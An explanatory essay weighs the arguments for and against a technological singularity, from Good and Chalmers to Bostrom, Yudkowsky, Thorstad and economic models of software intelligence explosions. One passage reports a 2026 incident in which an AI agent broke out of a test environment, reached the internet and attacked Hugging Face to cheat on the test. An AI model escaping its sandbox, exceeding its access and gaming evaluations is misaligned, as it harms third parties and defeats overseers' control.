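# Will human-level AI lead to a technological singularity? The arguments for and against

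## What the singularity thesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up technological change so much that people can neither control nor reverse it. The singularity thesis holds that human-level AI will cause such a period. Human-level AI is AI that can do the intellectual work of skilled people, including research, about as well as they can. Because this work includes designing AI systems, human-level AI could help build better systems, which could help build even better ones, with or without human researchers. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

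### Where the idea came from

The idea dates from the early years of computing. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), reports that in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) described how this might happen. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, whose makers would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. At that point he expected an "explosive development in science".

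The term "intelligence explosion" comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

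Physicists use the word "singularity" for a point, such as the centre of a black hole, where their equations stop giving usable answers; the essay *Is This the Singularity?* compares it to dividing by zero. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann remarked in conversation that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching a singularity in human history. He apparently meant ordinary progress; the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the word to machines more intelligent than people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster. He argued that superhuman intelligence would bring another speed-up of that size. He foresaw "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and a point past which existing models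 of the world would be useless for prediction.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period in which human life "will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil reasoned more from long trends in technology than from a single invention. He expected people to merge with their machines and gain power over their fates. Vinge also uses the word "singularity", but his view of how much control people would have is nearly the opposite.

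### The separate claims inside the thesis

These writers disagree because the thesis bundles several claims together:

1. AI reaches human level.
2. AI improves itself, each system helping to build a more able successor.
3. The abilities of AI grow at an accelerating rate, and go on doing so through many doublings. This is the intelligence explosion.
4. Technology as a whole speeds up: medicine, energy, manufacturing and weapons as well as software.
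5. People cannot control the process.
6. People cannot undo it.

A reader can accept the claims at the top of this list while rejecting those further down. Someone may agree that AI will help to build better AI but expect each round of improvement to be harder than the last, so the process slows down. Someone else may expect an explosion in what software can do, but think that running drug trials and building power stations will take about as long as they do now. Kurzweil accepted that the change would be irreversible but denied that people would be its victims.

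Control and reversibility are also distinct, because a technology can have one without the other. In July 2026 an agent running on two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a closed test environment. It reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that OpenAI had lost control of the agent for a time but could still shut the models down. Electricity is the opposite case, since governments regulate it closely but no country could now give it up.

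The thesis starts from human-level AI and asserts every claim below that on the list, so it is less probable than any one of those claims alone. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the five claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the claims above it hold. The thesis as a whole then has a chance of about 33 per cent, so a person could think every step likely and still think the singularity unlikely.

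### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the thesis, states it more exactly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He says that any version must name a quantity, claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

Thorstad examines growth in the general intelligence of artificial agents. Some critics doubt that general intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. Thorstad sets that doubt aside and grants that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the claimed growth. Using general intelligence as the measure still affects what the evidence can show. Engineers can measure the speed of chips or the cost of running a model, but a thousandfold improvement in either need not make a system a thousand times as intelligent, and it is unclear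 what that would mean. Thorstad cites a claim that machine intelligence has grown thirty-three-million-fold in fifty years, and he asks what notion of intelligence could make that figure true and still let it support the argument.

"Accelerating" is also ambiguous, because growth can be measured in absolute or relative terms. A rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms, but equals a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms. Economists and most other people who talk about growth rates mean relative growth, expressed as a percentage per year. By that measure, a quantity that doubles every two years is not accelerating, because its percentage growth is constant. Growth must be faster than exponential to count as accelerating in this stricter sense.

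Thorstad assesses the discontinuity by how far the thesis's advocates expect machines to surpass people. The researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set a minimum of a hundred to a thousand times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Reaching either level would take sustained growth rather than a short burst of progress.

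This version of the thesis is demanding, which makes it easier to argue against. Evidence that growth will stop short of Chalmers's machine counts heavily against an explosion on that scale, but less against a loss of control, because AI could escape human control well before it reached a thousand times human intelligence.

### Kinds of growth

How long a thousandfold rise would take depends almost entirely on the kind of growth. In the table below, the exponential figures are Thorstad's, and he takes the hyperbolic example from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The linear and doubly exponential rows are simple illustrations.

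| Kind of growth | Rule | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds the starting amount again every year | 999 years |
| Exponential, slow | Grows 2 per cent a year | Almost 350 years |
| Exponential, fast | Doubles every two years | 20 years |
| Doubly exponential | Starts at one doubling in two years, and the growth rate itself doubles every five years | Between nine and ten years |
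| Hyperbolic | Doubles in the first 7.5 months, then ever faster | 17.9 months, with infinity at 18 |
| S-shaped | Starts like exponential growth, then flattens towards a ceiling | Depends on the ceiling; it may never come |

Even ordinary exponential growth surprises people. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who sees lily pads on less than 1 per cent of the water and goes on holiday. A few weeks later the pads cover the lake, because seven doublings have multiplied them by 128. In doubly exponential growth, each doubling also takes less time than the last. Kurzweil thought he saw this pattern in the computing power that a given sum of money buys.

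Hyperbolic growth is different in kind because its equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of doublings then fits into two years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something must break the trend before that date. A hyperbolic curve is therefore best read as a forecast of very fast growth up to some limit that the equation leaves out. Kurzweil expected growth rates to stay finite, though steep enough to "rupture the fabric of human history". An intelligence explosion likewise requires only many doublings at increasing speed.

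Sceptics' favourite warning is that growth that looks exponential may turn out to follow an S-shaped curve. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century its growth looked exponential or even hyperbolic. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the population would become infinite by 2026 if hyperbolic growth continued. By 2019 the United Nations was projecting that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

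The early part of an S-curve gives almost no sign of the ceiling. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first double every two years, but one can grow without limit and the other has a ceiling of 1,000. After ten years they stand at 32 and 31, and after twenty at about 1,000 and 500. During the first decade, it would be very hard to tell from measurements which curve a quantity was on. Rapid progress in AI today is therefore compatible with both an explosion and a plateau, and choosing between them requires an argument about what drives the growth and what might limit it.

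### How able AI is in late 2026

AI now does some work that no person had managed to do. According to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model in October 2026. The papers addressed more than 370 open problems, including some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. One of the company's models also solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in a speech that AI systems are more capable than the vast majority of software engineers (*Import AI 477*, 2026). He added that researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and that AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment on their own.

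The same systems have odd gaps. They do not keep learning from their work as an employee would. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Bostrom, who compares using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had earlier made a bet about ten things that an AI as good as the best human experts should be able to do. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, written in July 2026, he judged that systems at the time could do at most two of them. OpenAI's mathematical papers came out some months later, so the count may be out of date.

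AI's abilities are so uneven that nobody can name the day on which it reaches human level. That day has passed if the test is proving theorems, but not if the test is every task that a skilled person does. By the time AI can do all of those tasks, it will be far better than people at most of them. For the singularity thesis, the most important tasks are those involved in building better AI: writing code, choosing experiments, and judging which results to trust. A system could be very bad at many everyday tasks and still begin a cycle in which each AI builds a better one.

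### The claims that it has already begun

In 2026 several leaders of technology companies said that the singularity had arrived or was close. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its "foothills". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, days after his company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In August the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered it on January 1st, though they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Clark said in his October speech to the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun.

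Marcus attributes much of this to salesmanship, and most of the speakers do sell AI. But commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation, because Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

The speakers mean different things by "singularity". For Clark, it is AI speeding up science and technology until people find it hard to keep up. Mathematics in late 2026 comes close to that description, since Kahn reports that mathematicians expect to need months, perhaps years, to work through OpenAI's proofs. Stripe's evidence was that the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year. Those figures show that AI has made it easier to start a business, which is far from a runaway process. In a 2025 essay, Altman described a "gentle singularity", a gradual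 change in which each new ability soon becomes routine.

The replies start from stricter definitions. In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?*, a reply to Altman from the University of Sydney, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) say that machine intelligence must repeatedly improve itself and must exceed human intelligence. They find that neither requirement has been met. A model's numerical weights, which determine what it does, are fixed once training ends, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. A more intelligent model requires a new training run, which people start. On the second requirement, they argue that there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb, since AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

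Recursive self-improvement can run from one model to the next without any model altering itself, just as a species can change although no animal rewrites its own genes, so fixed weights don't rule it out. Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them. They show that people still start and direct each round, which is relevant to control. The lack of a single scale of intelligence is a good reason to distrust any single date for machines "surpassing" people, but recursive self-improvement requires only the skills used in AI research.

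Marcus considers each definition in turn. He argues that technology has not accelerated beyond human control, because people could still switch the systems off and a person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. He adds that people have not merged with machines and that Good's ultraintelligent machine does not exist, and he does not think the future has become impossible to foresee. He accepts that superintelligence may come one day, though most likely not in this decade, and considers Hassabis's "foothills" the safer description.

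Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. He also doubts that people would notice crossing into a singularity, just as someone falling into a large black hole would see nothing change at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. If he is right, the fact that daily life in 2026 seems ordinary is poor evidence that no threshold has passed. It doesn't support Altman's case either, because evidence of a change that nobody can feel has to come from measurements.

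Most of the dispute goes away once each speaker specifies which claim they mean. Clark is talking about the pace of science, while Marcus's best argument is about the ability to switch AI off, so both could be right. Clark also calls for foresight and restraint in developing AI, which makes sense only if people can still exercise them.

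## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion long predates the AI systems of 2026 and relies more on reasoning than on measurement. It starts from a paragraph Good published in 1965, which later writers corrected, formalized and criticized.

### Good's inference

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. An intelligence explosion also requires the machine to design one better than itself.

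Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that the first machine more intelligent than people could start an intelligence explosion. Because people built this machine, it can't be better than the best machine they are able to build. If it is better than people at design, it can build a machine better than any they could build, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows.

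The repaired argument still has two weak points. Good compares his machine with any one person, but large teams design AI systems, and a machine could outdo each member of a team while achieving less than the whole team. That may not matter much, since people could run many copies of the machine. The bigger problem is that intelligence could keep rising forever without rising far. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10 per cent more intelligent, the second builds one that is 5 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Thorstad disputes this step of the argument because he doubts that the gains would stay the same size.

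### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. He calls this AI+.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI++, the machine that stands to the most intelligent person as that person stands to a mouse.

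He qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters". He allows centuries for the first premise to come true, and decades for each of the others.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on whether the method used to build the first human-level AI can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Machine learning can, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, whereas getting better at biological reproduction would not produce more intelligent children. The premise would also fail if human intelligence were the maximum possible, but Chalmers sees little reason to think evolution stopped exactly there.

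The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker can build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If AI++ means a hundred times the starting level of intelligence, gains of 10 per cent per generation would reach it in 49 generations, and doublings would reach it in seven. Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and says that denying it may be the most promising way to resist the conclusion. The thesis has to hold only for one type of machine, and only for enough generations to reach AI++.

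The argument also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers admits that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, where each tenfold gain counts as a single step. But he can restate the argument without the word "intelligence". If people can create systems that program better than they do, and those systems can create better programmers in turn, programming ability will explode, along with any ability that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, in reply to a critic, describes this version as more plausible than those that treat intelligence as a single quantity. This version also answers the objection that people and machines can't be compared on a common scale.

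Chalmers divides what could prevent an intelligence explosion into obstacles to the growth in intelligence and defeaters, which stop a system from using a capacity it has.

| Kind | What would happen | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Structural obstacle | Intelligence has a ceiling close to ours, people can't build anything above themselves, or gains shrink each generation | Shrinking gains are the most serious of these |
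| Correlation obstacle | Programming ability explodes, but the abilities people care about don't rise with it | An open question, though he expects enough of them to rise |
| Situational defeater | A disaster, or a shortage of energy or money, stops the work | Possible, but energy should last for many generations |
| Motivational defeater | People or machines don't want to build successors, or stop others from doing so | The likeliest reason for an explosion not to happen |

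A machine might choose not to build a successor because it is intelligent enough to see that one would not serve its interests. Governments might also ban the work. When Chalmers raised this possibility at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not impose a ban, for fear that a foreign power would develop the technology first. Because of obstacles like these, which Chalmers calls defeaters, his conclusion concerns what intelligent systems will be able to do. A successful ban would therefore prevent the explosion without refuting his argument.

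Chalmers supports proportionality by comparing Turing with an average person. He says Turing was only slightly better at designing machines, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case, and the most favourable one, because it comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet could not have designed a computer.

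Chalmers can answer the charge of confusion by talking about design ability throughout. Thorstad foresaw this answer and replied that Turing's machines had no obvious design ability, and that Turing's own may have been far above average. The point about machines is weaker in 2026, when AI models write code for the systems around them, but the point about Turing still holds. One success in the 1940s is hardly evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving AI. Thorstad's objection leaves the proportionality thesis without support but doesn't show that it is false. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis.

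### Bostrom's effort and resistance

Bostrom's 2014 book replaces the proportionality thesis with two quantities. Effort is the amount of skilled design work that goes into improving a system; he calls it "optimization power". Resistance, or "recalcitrance", is how much effort one unit of improvement takes. Then:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort ÷ resistance

Improvement can therefore speed up even as it becomes harder, provided that effort grows fast enough. Bostrom expects effort to rise in two phases. In the first, a system reaches human level, and its promise attracts more researchers, money and computers. The second begins at a later crossover, when the system starts contributing more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, each gain in the system's ability also increases the effort that goes into improving it.

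He also gives reasons to expect low resistance to improvement around the human level. Programmers might have been missing one key insight. A system's general reasoning might overtake its specialized routines, so that previously hidden improvements suddenly raise its performance. A machine that reads as well as a child, but vastly faster, could absorb the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Its owners could also buy more computers. He concludes that takeoff, the move from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, would more probably take minutes to years than decades or centuries.

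Thorstad replies that Bostrom has no evidence that either the missing insight or the hidden improvements are likely, so appealing to them only restates the hope of an explosion. He finds larger libraries and more computers plausible improvements, but sees no reason why they should add up to superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, and the benefits have been limited. *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, also questions these gains, since unused data and spare hardware can each give only one boost and both seem to have been used up already. That looks right for data, because today's models are trained on much of the internet long before they can do a researcher's whole job. The notes conclude that the case for a fast takeoff must depend on an enormous rise in effort.

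Bostrom's best-known example combines that rise with falling resistance. It makes four assumptions:

- Before the AI can help much, people apply a constant amount of effort, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. He considers this roughly in line with past progress in chips and software.
- Constant effort that yields steady doublings means that resistance halves whenever capacity doubles.
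- Resistance continues to fall in this way after the crossover.
- The AI devotes all its capacity to improving itself, so its effort grows in step with its capacity.

If *I* is the system's capacity and *c* the constant human effort, capacity grows at the rate (*c* + *I*) × *I*. At the crossover, *I* equals *c*, so total effort is double the human effort alone. The next three doublings of capacity take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months, following the hyperbolic curve described earlier.

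The result depends heavily on the assumption about resistance. The table shows what happens under other assumptions when the AI supplies all the effort.

| As ability doubles, resistance | Growth | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | Hyperbolic | Half as long as the last |
| Stays the same | Exponential | As long as the last |
| Rises by about 40 per cent | Slower than exponential | About 1.4 times as long as the last |
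| Doubles | Linear | Twice as long as the last |

The bottom row comes from *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), which argues that resistance could easily rise as fast as intelligence if the easy discoveries come first. Benthall wrongly claims that Bostrom never mentions rising resistance, but the mathematics is sound. He also argues that an agent cannot improve its predictions much by rewriting itself. Its calculations can't be better than perfect, its hardware limits its speed, it has no intelligent way to choose its own starting assumptions, and better data has to come from outside. This is a good argument against a program that improves itself in isolation, but it is weaker against an AI that runs experiments, since a designer can test many architectures against data and build the best starting assumptions into the next system.

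Thorstad's most specific objection is that the example wrongly assumes hardware kept doubling on constant effort. The research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He takes this as evidence that resistance was rising, and concludes that Bostrom's model, once corrected, would not produce even exponential growth.

He is right about the effort, but the correction changes the example much less than he suggests. The effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, but Bostrom's resistance is effort per unit of improvement, and a doubling in 2014 added far more units than one in 1971. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold over the period, so a unit of extra capacity took about 165,000 times less effort at the end than at the start. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) makes the same point about the chip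 maker Intel, whose research spending grew exponentially while the power of its chips grew even faster. If the corrected figures are put into Bostrom's equation and the AI supplies all the effort, growth is still hyperbolic, but each doubling takes about 57 per cent as long as the last, instead of half as long.

Thorstad makes a stronger point about what these units measure, arguing that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If ability rises by the same amount each time hardware doubles, resistance did rise eighteenfold, and there is no explosion. Bostrom's defenders can reply that the loop depends on how much research gets done. A computer twice as powerful can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is cleverer. This reply doesn't settle the matter, because twice as many researchers need not make twice as many discoveries.

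Bostrom's curve also assumes that each round of AI improvement takes less time than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the length of a round, called the generation time, falls rapidly towards zero. If designing and testing a successor always takes at least a week, growth cannot reach infinity on a fixed date, though it could still be faster than exponential. This does not refute Bostrom's broader case, since he offered the equations only as illustrations and, as MIRI points out, expected physical limits to end the trend.

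### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky asks how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He compares this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to *k* new ones, so the reaction would grow if *k* was above 1 and die away if it was below 1. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod until *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron level then doubled every two minutes. If a few of the neutrons had not emerged after a delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. By this analogy, whether an AI's intelligence keeps growing depends on how much each round of self-improvement adds, and the speed of growth depends largely on how long each round takes.

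He sets out three possibilities. If *k* is well below 1, each gain takes exponentially more thought than the last, and self-improvement stalls. If it is just above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, with no single system getting far ahead of the others. If it is far above 1, a system that can rewrite its own software and acquire more computers improves faster than people can react, without waiting for new chip factories.

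Yudkowsky supports the last possibility by appealing to evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not require exponentially more natural selection. People then built all of science and technology with brains they could not enlarge or speed up. An AI could use its discoveries to improve the machinery that does its thinking, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours.

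Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too. The evolutionary record stops at the human brain, so it can't show what returns lie above it. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison greatly oversimplified and warns against choosing one historical curve as the model for AI. His examples support different conclusions. In chess, exponentially more computing power gives only steady gains in playing strength. But thanks to better software, Deep Rybka 3 earned a much higher rating than Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power.

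Yudkowsky's best reply to the sceptics uses the chip industry as an example. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and AI researchers running on those computers then take over. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, then four and a half, and computer speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't trust these dates, but he argues that progress would accelerate unless chips became far harder to improve just when AI took over the research, which would be a strange coincidence. This is persuasive for the thinking part of the work, but less so for building factories, which faster thought speeds up only in part.

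### The advantages of digital workers

Bostrom's defenders also stress that AI would have advantages over a human researcher even if it were no more intelligent.

- **Copying.** Training a human researcher takes decades. Once one AI can do the job, its owners can run as many copies as their computers allow.
- **Speed.** Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. MIRI calculates that scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour.
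- **Shared learning.** Copies could share memories, so that what one learns, all the others know. Models in 2026 fall short of this, because they don't keep learning from their work.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that running an AI faster only saves time. MIRI replies that the time saved is what matters, since a group that can fit centuries of research into a day has an enormous lead over everyone else. MIRI concedes that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, the time needed to build it may limit progress more than the speed of thinking does.

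Thorstad accepts that AI may have better memory, learn faster and need less specialization than people. But he thinks good ideas are like fish in a pond, where the easiest are caught first and faster anglers don't replenish the stock. In his view, the difficulty comes from the problem itself, so it remains whoever does the research. That is true, but it doesn't show that progress will slow. The rate of discovery can still rise if research capacity grows faster than good ideas become harder to find.

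### The step on which everything hangs

Thorstad agrees with the advocates on several points, despite the tone of the debate. He accepts that AI may come close to human intelligence, that early research often brings constant or even rising returns, and that a new kind of AI might well improve quickly at first. Few people argue that human intelligence is the highest possible, and research effort seems likely to rise once AI can supply it.

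An intelligence explosion depends on whether each round of improvement adds enough research ability to make up for the greater difficulty of the next, and on how many rounds this lasts. None of these philosophical arguments includes a numerical estimate of either. Chalmers gives one example from the early days of computing, Bostrom assumes a resistance curve, and Yudkowsky presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

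Self-improvement could stop long before it reaches AI++ and still change a great deal. If gains of 10 per cent lasted for only twenty generations, AI would reach nearly seven times its starting level, far short of a hundredfold increase. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes this middle position after reviewing the philosophers' criticism. It finds the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to affect safety.

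## The economic model of AI that does AI research

In the 2020s, economists and AI researchers began to estimate how much research ability each round of AI improvement adds and how much harder it makes the next round, which philosophers had left open. They use an equation that economists had written for research in general, and usually apply it to a case in which AI improves only its own software. The stock of chips stays fixed in this case, so progress doesn't have to wait for new factories.

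Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI software could improve in a runaway process, which they call a software intelligence explosion. It would begin once AI could do every task in AI research, from proposing an idea to testing it. They use "software" to mean everything in an AI system except the hardware: the design of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the programs that let the model use tools.

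Automation would first sharply increase the number of AI researchers. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a company that had just finished training could use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for the models of early 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. They guessed that so many extra researchers might cut the time software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two. The effective increase in researchers could be much smaller at first. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people.

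Progress could become four times faster and then slow down as the easy improvements run out, so a jump in speed is not by itself an explosion. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on whether the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty of finding improvements.

### From Jones's equation to a condition

The comparison uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. If a farm's harvest has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to fertilizer, 1 per cent more fertilizer raises the harvest by about 0.5 per cent. If the elasticity stays constant, doubling the fertilizer raises the harvest by about 41 per cent.

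In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which the pace of discovery depends on the amount of research labour and on the ideas that researchers already have. Applied to AI software, it reads:

gain in *A* per month = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. It doubles when half the computing power is enough. *L* is research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The result depends mostly on the two exponents:

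- **λ (lambda)** is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 52 per cent faster.
- **β (beta)** shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers its percentage growth rate by 29 per cent if the number of researchers doesn't change.

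With a fixed number of researchers, technology's percentage growth rate therefore keeps falling. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because exponential population growth had supplied more and more researchers.

AI can supply the labour itself. The amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, so *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the fixed stock of computing power. The equation becomes:

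gain in *A* per month = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency now has two opposite effects. It doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up progress by 52 per cent if λ is 0.6. It also makes the next improvement harder to find, which slows percentage growth by 29 per cent if β is 0.5. Together, these effects make growth about 7 per cent faster. If β is 0.8 instead, growth becomes about 13 per cent slower. Progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, or equivalently when λ/β is above 1.

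The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. If the ratio is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If it is below 1, progress slows because each doubling of efficiency requires more than a doubling of total effort.

The letter *r* has two meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. Eth and Davidson use it for λ/β, as do other papers from the research organization Forethought. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Under both definitions, 1 is the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress, but the values differ elsewhere. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, Forethought's *r* is 3 and Ord's is 1.4.

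### How fast the doublings come

The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. The figures below are illustrations calculated from the equation, not forecasts from any of the papers. They assume that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling after full automation takes four months.

| β | λ/β | The tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
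|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 months | About 30 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 13.9 months | About 81 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. In the top row, efficiency becomes infinite under the equation after about 60 months, while in the bottom row progress has nearly stalled by comparison. But the early months look similar. After three doublings, the accelerating case is less than a month ahead of the steady one.

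Eth and Davidson use more extreme values and leave out duplication, which amounts to setting λ at 1. They start from a doubling that takes one month. If λ/β is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If λ/β is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last and progress fizzles, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They reckon this roughly matches a year's total improvement in the leading systems of the time, including the gains from extra chips. So even if progress were slowing, it could still be very fast for a while in systems that had already reached human level.

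Duplicated work makes both outcomes less extreme. If λ is 0.6 and the ratios stay the same, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before in the first case, and 20 per cent longer in the second. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than people do, since copies can share databases more easily than people can share memories. That is plausible, although copies of one model may also be more likely to have the same idea.

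### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate λ/β before AI research is fully automated. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional test and explains that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the feedback loop should explode once AI does the research.

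Eth and Davidson conclude that algorithms have probably improved faster. For language models, they cite estimates that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and that the cost of running models of equal performance halved every 3.6 months from late 2021. They settle on about six months for both. For λ/β, they rely largely on Epoch AI's work on image recognition, which gave a central value of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central values for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

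Later estimates are broadly similar. Davidson and Tom Houlden published one in a 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, where they also modelled a mixed workforce in which AI does more of the work as it becomes more efficient. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares their estimate with his own and those of Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

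| Estimate | Kind of software | Central λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

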